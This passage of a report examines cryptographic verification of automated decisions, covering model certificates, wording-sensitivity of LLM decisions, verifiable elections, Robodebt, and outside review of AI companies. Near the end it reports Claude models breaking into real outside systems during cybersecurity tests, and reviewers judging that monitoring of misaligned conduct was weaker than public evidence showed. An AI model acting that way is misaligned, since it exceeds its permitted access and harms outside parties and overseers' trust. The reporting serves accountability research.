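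The choice of statistical method can determine whether a model passes. Uddin and colleagues use an illustrative limit of 5 points for the mortgage model's gap. When they resampled the held-out data, 95 percent of the gaps fell between 5.45 and 7.69 points, so the model seems to exceed the limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious, puts the true gap between 4.3 and 8.2 points, so the model could still be within the limit. The auditor should therefore announce both the method and the limit before drawing the sample. Small samples miss moderate violations under any method. In simulations by Uddin and colleagues, a true gap of 7 points led to a finding against the bank 89 percent of the time with 32,768 cases, but only 13 percent of the time with 1,024.

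Computing cost is no longer the main obstacle, even for large language models. If the auditor may see the individual answers, ordinary proofs of inference are enough. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 chip could produce 44,000 of these proofs in less than five days, for about $340 in rent, provided each case fits within 1,024 tokens.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, offer an indirect measure for when fresh cases are scarce. They repeatedly nudge the model's weights in small steps and record how much its errors on the training data grow. Models whose errors grow less tend to do better on new data. For one image-recognition network, proving this measure took 89 minutes, against an estimated 118,671 hours (more than 13 years) to prove the whole training run. A good result suggests quality but doesn't guarantee any particular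 accuracy. Tan and colleagues also assume that the training data is authentic, which an auditor who distrusts the provider can't take for granted.

### When a certificate stops applying

The bound from Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Suppose a model is right about 95 percent of salaried applicants and 70 percent of self-employed ones. If 10 percent of applicants are self-employed, its accuracy is 92.5 percent. If that share rises to 40 percent, accuracy falls to 85 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. ZK-SR117 includes a plan to compare new applicants with the original sample, but Uddin and colleagues haven't built that part, so certificates need an expiry date until it exists.

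A retrained model needs a new certificate. Uddin and colleagues confirmed that the software rejects a proof made for one version of their model if the verifier checks it against a retrained version. Even if the new version passes the same test, it may decide some cases differently. Two models that are each right 95 percent of the time can disagree about as many as 10 percent of applicants if they make their mistakes on different people. Someone refused before retraining might be approved afterward, with no change in their circumstances or in the certified accuracy.

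Fairness has several competing definitions, and a model can satisfy some and fail others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 600 of 1,000 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. Under demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, the gap is 20 points. Under equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, the gap is zero. To close the 20-point gap, the lender must refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who won't.

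Certifying only one property can also favor a model that is bad in other ways. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on data about reoffending, the neural network with no measurable gap between ethnic groups was right only 52 percent of the time, while one with a 25-point gap was right 67 percent. How much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap is a policy choice, and a proof can only confirm that the model meets the chosen limit.

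Any test by sampling can miss rare harms. If an auditor checks 4,612 fresh cases and finds no harmful decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 650 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean cases show that the rate is below 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million cases. A model that treats one particular person badly would almost certainly pass, as would a lottery program that always picks one friend.

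An agency can also change a language model's decisions without changing its weights, by editing the prompt, connecting a new database or letting the system store notes on earlier cases. A certificate should therefore cover the whole registered configuration and lapse whenever the agency edits it.

Memory is harder to handle, because the system may change with every case. This also undermines the sample-size calculation, which assumes that one test case doesn't affect the next. The auditor can avoid this problem by testing a frozen copy, but the certificate then applies only to that copy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* describes a more direct check, a 2026 experiment that keeps the written criteria fixed and varies only the past cases shown to the model, each marked as approved, denied or neither. An overseer could require a similar test of any system that looks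 up precedents.

### One policy, many wordings

Suppose an agency freezes the weights, the prompt, the documents and the random seed. Every applicant then faces literally the same rule, since the same text always produces the same decision. But the rule can depend on any detail of the text, including word choice and grammar, which the written policy given to the model probably doesn't mention. So two people with identical facts can get different decisions because they write differently.

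In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how often this happens. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The systems were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text.

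Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Gaps this small would satisfy a group-fairness certificate with a 2-point margin. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time.

Even a low rate of disagreement between wordings can affect a large share of recipients when few people receive money. Suppose a system awards money in 9 percent of cases and two wordings lead to different decisions in 4 percent. Suppose also that in half of those disagreements, or 2 percent of all cases, the person receives money under the first wording but not the second. Then about two in nine of the people who received money under the first wording would not have received it under the second.

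The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. Some rewrites did alter a fact that could matter. Two other language models, acting as auditors, flagged 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites for this, but the inconsistency remained among those that neither flagged. The two OpenAI models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

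The wording of the policy can also matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a test in which language models judged whether an AI agent had broken a written policy. In one example, the agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. A Claude Haiku model called this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". This single example doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it suggests that an agency could change a model's judgments by rewording a policy, even if it didn't mean to change the rule.

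Making the software repeatable doesn't solve this. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that neither reducing randomness nor having the model look up documents guarantees the same answer to equivalent questions. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision, as Priest tried, removed about 90 percent of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status but made individual decisions no more stable. Averaging the results of three standard styles reduced disagreement about money by less than one percentage point.

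An overseer could also require consistency to be certified separately. After the agency commits to its system, the auditor would draw fresh cases, have each one reworded, and require a proof that the decisions on the two versions differ in no more than, say, 1 percent of cases. A 2-point margin of error is too wide to test a 1 percent limit, and a half-point margin would require about 74,000 pairs under Hoeffding's inequality. The auditor would also need better rewrites than Priest's, since a test for 1 percent disagreement means little if 3 percent of the rewrites change the facts.

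The agency could run an individual applicant's case in several registered wordings and send it to a person if the decisions differ. Priest instead tested referring cases when the model's probabilities indicated uncertainty, and detected no resulting disparity between groups.

Where the policy is precise enough, it seems better to have the language model only extract the facts from an application, such as income, dates and the amount in dispute, and have an ordinary program make the decision by applying the rule to them. The application's wording may still affect what the model extracts, but applicants can check a short list of facts about themselves and correct it before the decision.

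## Checking the idea against the record of verifiable elections

Cryptographers have been designing elections with provable results since the early 1980s, and governments have used some of the designs in binding votes. No other automated decision has such a long record. Elections are also an easy case in some ways, because the counting rule is simple, the losing side has every reason to look for mistakes, and everyone knows the date months ahead. Problems that arise even under these conditions are likely to be worse in a benefits office.

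### Results that don't depend on the software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a test for voting systems. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

A touchscreen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails this test. If it stores the wrong candidate, every recount will repeat the mistake. The machine passes if it also prints each vote on paper for the voter to read before casting it, because officials can later count the papers by hand. If the law accepts those papers as the official ballots, the hand count also supplies the correct result. Rivest and Wack call such a system strongly software-independent. If the papers can only reveal the error, the system is weakly software-independent, and officials have to hold the election again.

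Confirming that a voting machine runs certified software shows only that it has the version the laboratory tested, including any errors the laboratory missed. Running some machines through a mock vote on election day doesn't help much either. Rivest and Wack mention a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be repeated. A mock vote would probably not have revealed the limit.

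The 2012 visa lottery would have failed the test too. Entrants noticed the fault because it was enormous, but they could not have detected a 1 percent advantage for early applicants.

### Three checks on a secret ballot

End-to-end verifiable voting tries to achieve software independence with cryptography. The voter's device encrypts the vote, and the election office keeps a list of encrypted ballots that it can't secretly change. Voters and observers can then make three checks:

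- Cast as intended: the encrypted ballot contains the choice the voter made.
- Recorded as cast: that ballot is on the list, unaltered.
- Tallied as recorded: the announced result is the correct count of the ballots on the list.

Helios, a free online system that universities and associations use, handles the first check with a challenge. The device encrypts the vote and shows a hash of it, which commits the device to that ballot. The voter then either casts the ballot or opens it. If she opens it, the device has to reveal the random values it used, and she can confirm on another computer that the ballot contains her choice. She then discards it and prepares a new one. Because the device commits before she chooses, a voter who decides by coin flip has an even chance of exposing a device that cheats.

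For the second check, the voter looks for her hash on the public list. For the third, anyone can run a program that verifies zero-knowledge proofs of the count.

None of this exposes ballots that officials cast in the names of people who stayed at home. Observers can look for those by comparing the number of ballots with the list of people who voted, and by asking some of the people on the list whether they did. Such checks are harder in a visa lottery, because there is no electoral roll of everyone who might apply.

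### When few voters check

Most voters will not bother with the first two checks, but a small minority can be enough. If 5 percent of voters check and someone alters 100 votes without knowing who will check, the chance that at least one checker meets an altered vote is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

With ten altered votes, the chance is only 40 percent.

Five percent is close to the actual checking rate in Estonia, which has offered online voting since 2005. Since 2013, Estonians have been able to scan a code with their phone after voting and see which candidate the server has recorded for them. About 4 percent of online voters did so in the first few elections. At that rate, if 100 votes were altered, the chance that at least one of the affected voters would check is 98.3 percent.

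People also overlook errors in front of them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan reported on a mock election in which machines printed one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 40 percent of voters looked over their printed ballots, and fewer than 7 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

Even if a voter notices that her vote was altered, officials may not believe her. Suppose 100,000 people vote online, 5,000 of them check their votes, and one honest checker in a thousand misreads the screen or forgets what they chose. The election office should then expect about five mistaken complaints even if no votes are altered. If someone alters 100 votes, it should expect about ten complaints in total. But about one honest election in 31 would also produce ten or more complaints by chance, and five people lying about their votes could bring the total to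 ten as well. Altering 1,000 votes would bring about 50 genuine complaints, which would be hard to dismiss. Altering only 100 could still decide a close race, because moving 100 votes from one candidate to another changes the margin by 200.

Whether a voter can prove her complaint depends on which check failed. If the server signed a receipt for her encrypted ballot and the ballot is missing from the list, the receipt proves her complaint. If the ballot contains the wrong choice, she usually has no evidence of what she tapped on the screen. This is partly deliberate, since a voter who could prove her choice to officials could also prove it to someone who had paid for her vote. In Estonia she can correct her own vote by voting again, since only the last one counts, but this doesn't help the 95 other people who never checked.

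Loan and visa applicants are in a stronger position than voters, because nobody needs to stop them from showing a judge what they submitted, along with the office's signed receipt.

In another respect, though, voluntary checking is much weaker for loan decisions than for elections. An altered vote always wrongs the voter who cast it, but a friend whose loan an official approved by breaking the rules has no reason to complain. An overseer therefore has to check a random sample of decisions that includes approvals.

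### Switzerland: false proofs that passed

Swiss Post runs an online voting system that the Spanish company Scytl originally built. Four cantons had used one version since 2016 and were allowed to offer it to up to half of their voters. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version for all voters. Federal rules required this version to let voters check their own votes and auditors check the count.

Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After she voted, the system sent back the codes for the answers it had received, and she compared them with her sheet. Once voting closed, several servers in turn shuffled and re-encrypted the ballots, so that nobody could link a decrypted vote to a person. A dishonest server could have replaced ballots during the shuffle, so each had to prove that its output contained the same votes as its input.

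In March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. The proof relied on commitments similar to the Pedersen commitments described earlier, which are binding only if nobody knows how their public elements are related. The Swiss system gave no evidence of how those elements were chosen, so a server that had chosen them itself could know the relation and open its commitments to different values. The NSA's unexplained seeds raised a similar doubt, but the weakness in the Swiss system was certain.

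Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, describe further faults. One was in the hashing that takes the place of a verifier's coin flips. Suppose a voter's device has to prove that *K* = *g*ᵏ and *F* = *E*ᵏ for the same secret *k*. It picks two values *B*₁ and *B*₂, computes the challenge *c* by hashing, and has to supply a *z* for which

*g*ᶻ = *B*₁*K*ᶜ and *E*ᶻ = *B*₂*F*ᶜ.

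The hash should cover everything in the claim, but the Swiss program hashed *K*, *F*, *B*₁ and *B*₂ and left out *E*. A cheat could exploit this as follows:

1. Pick *k* and *a*, and set *K* = *g*ᵏ and *B*₁ = *g*ᵃ.
2. Pick any *F* and *B*₂, and compute the challenge *c*.
3. Set *z* = *a* + *ck*, which satisfies the first equation.
4. Calculate the *E* that satisfies the second equation.

The proof passes, although *F* is almost certainly not *E*ᵏ. A lottery has the same weakness if officials can change the list of entries after drawing the seed.

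A corrupted device could use this trick to submit a meaningless vote and still get the right codes back, so the voter would be satisfied even though her vote would be invalid at the count. A related fault let a cheating decryption server replace valid votes with nonsense. Haines and colleagues accept that people might notice a problem in some of these cases, but the proofs would have passed. They also found that a report on the system's security described a sound version of the decryption proof, while the specification and the program used a different one.

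The researchers told the Federal Chancellery and Swiss Post before they published. The cantons used no version of the system in the May 2019 referendum or in that October's federal elections, but both votes went ahead because people could still vote by post or in person. In June 2019 the government, the Federal Council, postponed its plan to make online voting a regular option and cited the disclosures, as Lewis recounts in *Evoting security research*.

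Trials resumed in 2023 with a reworked system, under rules the government had revised in 2022. The rules limit online voting to 30 percent of a canton's electorate and 10 percent of the national electorate, and require the operator to publish the source code and reward people who find faults. The Swiss Federal Chancellery now commissions the independent examinations itself. According to the Swiss government, a canton needs a basic licence from the Federal Council and then the Chancellery's authorisation for each vote. In the 2026 public test, outside hackers reported six weaknesses, none critical, and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). Geneva, which once ran its own system, plans to resume online voting using Swiss Post's system, as Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reports.

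The counting rule was simple, but that gave no protection in this case because the faults were in the proofs. The same mistakes could occur in proofs about a lender's scoring rule. A proof about a language model involves far more calculation, so its designers have more chances to make such mistakes.

Haines and colleagues credit the discovery to a Swiss ordinance that required public code and let anyone study it and publish the results. One of the faults also turned up in a system used in New South Wales, and many other countries bought software from the same company without publishing the code. Other agencies could copy the Swiss requirement fairly easily, even if their rules are secret. They should also let people publish what they find. Swiss Post offered its code under an agreement that restricted publication for 45 days after the last exchange about a fault, and the researchers worked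 from copies circulating freely online.

The scrutiny that voting systems receive would be harder to reproduce for other public algorithms. Academics have specialised in voting systems for decades, and finding a flaw in a national election builds a researcher's reputation. Few of them will spend weeks on the verifier for one city's housing list, so agencies would do better to share a few widely used proof systems than to commission their own.

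### Germany: a check that any citizen can make

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically. A federal institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing company secrets.

Two voters complained, and on 3 March 2009 the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The judges based this requirement on the constitution's principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law, since an election is how the people hand power to parliament.

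The court held that the usual safeguards of seals, guarded storage and comparison with an approved sample could not make up for the missing check. Publishing the test reports or the source code would not help much either, because only specialists can evaluate them and the tests take place long before anyone votes. The judges were also not persuaded by the promise of faster results, because Germany usually has a preliminary result within hours of a paper election.

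The court did not ban voting machines. It would accept a machine that prints a paper record for the voter to check, or a scanner that reads paper ballots. The judges left open whether other technical methods could qualify.

An end-to-end verifiable system without paper would probably have trouble satisfying a judgment that requires citizens to be able to check for themselves. A voter can look up her own ballot on a list, but to check the count she has to trust a program or someone who understands the proofs. The system's supporters could reply that she can choose any expert she likes, including one from the party she voted for. That is much better than relying on a ministry, but it is hard to reconcile with the judgment's requirement.

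The court refused to order a new election. Nobody had shown that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, and the judges gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place. The complainants still won on the law, and the state had to pay most of their costs.

The ruling doesn't legally extend to decisions about loans or visas, because it rests on the special role of elections. But the court's objection to certification applies to those decisions too, because approving a sample in advance doesn't show what a machine does when it is used, as the rigged lottery machines in the United States demonstrated.

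Checking paper records by hand works only for simple rules. Volunteers can recount ballots because counting is easy. If a benefits office prints the recorded income, the limit and the payment on its decision letter, most people could redo the sum. A model with billions of weights does too much arithmetic for anyone to redo by hand.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for academic cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios. In 2025 it divided the decryption key among three trustees, and decrypting the result required all three shares. One trustee lost his share, so nobody could decrypt the total, although the votes were intact. The association's announcement, forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

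Rivest and Wack had noted in 2006 that a cryptographic system can recover from errors only if the administrators still have their keys.

The association announced the failure on 21 November 2025 and started a new election the same day. NDTV reports that it ran until 20 December with the same electoral roll. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Any two of the three shares are now enough to open a result, and trustees must follow a set procedure for protecting their keys, according to Heise's *WTF*.

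Readers who commented on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* pointed out that two trustees can now collude to read individual votes or learn the result early, though they would still need a valid proof to announce a false result.

The size of this trade-off depends on the number of trustees. Suppose each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing their share and a 2 percent chance of being willing to cheat, independently of the others.

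| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can open the result | Chance that enough trustees would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Having five trustees, any three of whom can open the result, is safer on both counts than the association's new arrangement, but it requires finding two more people.

The calculation assumes that the trustees won't all fail for the same reason, but a failure of that kind happened in Basel a few months later. On 8 March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes in a national referendum. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed, traces the problem to a USB stick, and quotes a voter abroad who said the canton had told her too late for her to vote another way. The failure led to an external investigation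 and a criminal probe. The canton suspended online voting until the end of the year, according to a parliamentary question, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Schriftliche Anfrage betreffend Teilnahme-Möglichkeiten von Auslandschweizerinnen und -Schweizern* (2026). Splitting a key among several people gives little protection if they all depend on the same device or the same instructions.

The IACR could repeat its vote within a month, with little trouble for anyone. An agency that loses the keys to its records can no longer prove how it originally decided its cases. It can decide them again, but by then people may have lost a home or left the country.

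An agency also needs its keys for much longer. Election trustees use their shares within weeks of receiving them, but a court may ask for a sealed record ten years after the decision. If each of five institutions has a 2 percent chance of losing its share each year and nobody checks the shares, the chance that fewer than three survive the decade is 4.6 percent. If the institutions open a test record together every year and replace any missing shares, the chance falls below 0.1 percent.

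## Deciding what must stay with courts, regulators and auditors

An agency that can prove it followed its registered rule in every case might ask why it still needs an ombudsman, an auditor and an appeals tribunal. Overseers are slow and expensive, they examine a handful of cases, and they depend heavily on what officials tell them. A proof can cover every case, and anyone can check it without believing an official. The argument that proofs could replace oversight is a serious one, but it needs five premises:

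1. The rule is lawful and justified.
2. The inputs are true.
3. The proved statement is the one that matters.
4. Somebody checks the proofs.
5. A failed check has consequences.

Real cases show how each premise of this argument can fail. Kroll and colleagues don't make the argument, but an agency that needs to cut its budget might well do so.

### Robodebt: a consistent rule that was unlawful

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that used an automated calculation to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, the scheme started as a pilot early that year and ran under several names until late 2019. The agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax office data. If the two differed and nobody explained why, it averaged the tax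 office's figure over time and calculated a debt from the average.

Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady incomes. Suppose, with simplified figures, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A seasonal worker earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing, so the worker owes nothing. But the year's income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only $50. Averaging would therefore show an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a debt of $5,850.

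*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

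The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019 and that the government and the victims reached a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The government also cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging in 2020, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in the report she delivered in July 2023.

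If the agency had registered its averaging rule in 2015, sealed every input and attached a proof to every debt, all the proofs would have been valid, including the one for the seasonal worker's $5,850. The proofs might even have prolonged the scheme, because ministers could truthfully have told parliament that every calculation had been mathematically verified.

Proofs would have exposed some lesser failings. The agency put markers on the files of certain vulnerable people, whom it was meant to exclude from the scheme or give extra help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says staff applied these markers inconsistently and the markers often lapsed. If the registered rule had barred debt notices to anyone with a current marker, the agency could not have produced a valid proof for a notice sent to such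 a person. But if the program itself let markers expire, the expiry would have been part of the rule, and a notice sent after a marker expired could still have had a valid proof. A log would at least have recorded when each marker disappeared.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends documenting who is exempt, writing the exemptions into the technical specification, and ending automatic expiry. A log would also have made refunds easier by recording which debts used averaged income.

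People who favour verifiable design can reply that verification can cover more than procedural regularity. Lawyers and programmers could have written the legal calculation as a specification: for each fortnight, subtract the person's entitlement at that fortnight's income from the amount paid, then add up the results. Any attempt to prove that the averaging program met this specification would have failed, with the seasonal worker as a counterexample. Kroll and colleagues also argue that their tools force people to consider a rule's effects more carefully and examine legal standards more closely.

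This is a good reply, because the law here was precise enough to program. But officials could have ignored a failed proof. The New Daily reports evidence that they ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Several of the Commission's recommendations therefore concern who sees legal advice. New policy proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law, include any advice on that question, and state whether the government's own solicitor had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. A department that left advice in draft would have to record why.

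### Accurate figures that mislead

Robodebt also shows why it is hard to guarantee that inputs are true. A digital signature proves where a figure came from, but not that the figure is suitable evidence for the decision. Even if the tax office had signed a correct annual income figure, the fortnightly income that the agency derived from it would still have been false for anyone whose pay varied.

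A designer could have required a signed payslip for every fortnight and made the program refuse to calculate a debt without one. That would have prevented most of the harm. But Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and people don't usually keep payslips that long. Somebody has to decide who loses when the evidence is missing, and no cryptographic method can determine who that should be. Robodebt put the burden on recipients, some of whom, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

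Even with sound inputs, a true statement can mislead. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

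Suppose Anthropic had sealed its data and proved in zero knowledge that this indicator was below two. The proof would have been valid, but readers would have had much the same impression as before. An accuracy certificate on data the provider already knew has a similar defect, since the score is correct but provides little evidence of accuracy on new cases.

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer choose the statement. An overseer who had asked for the indicator to one decimal place would have received 2.0. This works well when regulators know what they want to measure, as with a lender's approval rates, but less well in a new field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans to "verify" and "audit" AI companies' safety are premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies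 don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that such standards can develop. Until they do, an overseer may not know what to ask a company to prove.

### Checks that came late or changed nothing

Tamper-evident records are useful only if somebody examines them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

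The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and the search found no other cases as serious. The transcript of the fourth incident had existed for months, and a test for tampering would have found nothing wrong with it. The incident came to light because staff had to assemble records for an outsider.

Checking a proof takes no judgement, so a computer can do it every time. An agency's mailing system could block any debt notice that lacked a valid proof, much as a browser rejects a website certificate that hasn't been publicly logged. This is a convincing case for automating checks of procedural regularity, but it doesn't extend to records that somebody has to read and interpret.

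A failed check may also change nothing. Under Robodebt, people could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many of its first-tier decisions rejected income averaging. Several oversight agencies also examined the scheme. It still continued, because a ruling on one person's debt left everyone else's in place. The Commission recommended a system for alerting senior staff to important tribunal decisions, and publication of significant first-instance decisions on social security, which suggests how officials could lose sight of such rulings.

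Robodebt suggests that institutions cannot always be relied on for accountability. Australia had a tribunal, an ombudsman, courts and a critical press, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission's report also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. A public log linking each debt to the outcome of any appeal would have let outsiders count how often averaged debts failed on appeal, and that count would have been harder to ignore than scattered rulings.

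A log of calculations could not have shown what officials knew, but the Commission could order people to testify and produce documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) counts more than 958,000 documents, 115 witnesses and 303 hours of hearings. APRA puts the Commission's budget at A$30 million, less than two percent of the debts the scheme had raised. Delay was a bigger problem than the expense. The report appeared eight years after the scheme began, and the inquiry took place only because a new government had promised one during its election campaign.

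### Where scholars place the limits

Kroll and colleagues distinguish checks made before a system runs from review of its decisions afterwards, and they want the checks to guarantee that the review can work. They also write that publishing a rule doesn't replace reviewing particular decisions. In their view, officials can't excuse themselves by saying a system is too complex to understand, because choosing such a system was itself a decision.

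Much of this builds on *Technological Due Process* (2008) by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, which Kroll and colleagues cite for its account of systemic errors in automated benefit decisions. Citron argued that programmers change policy when they translate it into code, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. In Colorado's benefits system, programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron proposed audit trails that would tell people which rules had decided their cases, and wanted hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on a computer's output. Cryptography could make those audit trails much harder to falsify. But if Colorado had cryptographically committed to its incorrect rules, it could have proved that it followed them, and recipients would still have needed a hearing to get them corrected.

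In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that looking inside a system isn't enough to hold it accountable, because people may not understand what they see, or may understand it but have no power to change it. Ananny and Crawford also count the people and organisations around the code as part of the system. Kroll and colleagues share their doubts about transparency, but the point about power also applies to proofs. By the end of 2016, Robodebt's critics understood its income averaging and knew more than a proof would have told them, but they couldn't stop it for another three years.

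In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many people contribute to a system, so responsibility is hard to assign; developers treat bugs as inevitable; people blame the computer; and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes all four worse.

Verifiable records would help with some of these barriers. If each supplier signs its own component, an investigator can trace an error to one of them, and an agency that has proved its program ran as registered can't blame a malfunction. But a proof doesn't remove bugs from the registered program, and only law can make a supplier liable for them.

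Kroll's later paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that records should establish how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. For Robodebt, those records would include the legal advice, the savings estimates and the reasons for going ahead. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind their estimates and that the public service set standards for recording important decisions and discussions. An agency can easily seal and date such documents, but it can't prove that it wrote down everything people said.

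Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that institutions have limits too, because accountability can verify compliance with an agreed standard but can't supply the standard. Participants also have to agree on who owes an account to whom. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorize it but poorly to the people its decisions affect. An agency that reported faithfully to ministers on how much money it had recovered would be accountable in the same one-sided way.

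None of the scholars objects to better records, and Kroll and colleagues never claim that records are enough. Their practical disagreement is over what to fix first. Robodebt is a case for starting with the power to question officials and stop a scheme. The 2012 visa lottery is a better case for starting with the technology, because everyone agreed that the draw should be random and the dispute was mainly about what the program had done.

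### A reviewer who can see the secrets

Courts and regulators can already examine secrets without publishing them by letting a trusted person read them in confidence. AI companies have begun to allow this voluntarily. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

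In October 2026 METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, this time on the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

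A zero-knowledge proof could hardly have revealed this, because somebody has to write down a statement before anyone can prove it, and outsiders didn't know that the examples existed. A reader with access to the whole file can notice something nobody had thought to ask about, and can weigh evidence that has no single meaning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the withheld evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

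The public, however, has to trust the reviewer. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was at least free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

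METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have read the evidence the same way.

A UK House of Commons committee met the same obstacle when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December 2026, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked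 for a copy by 11 December and mentioned no penalty for refusing.

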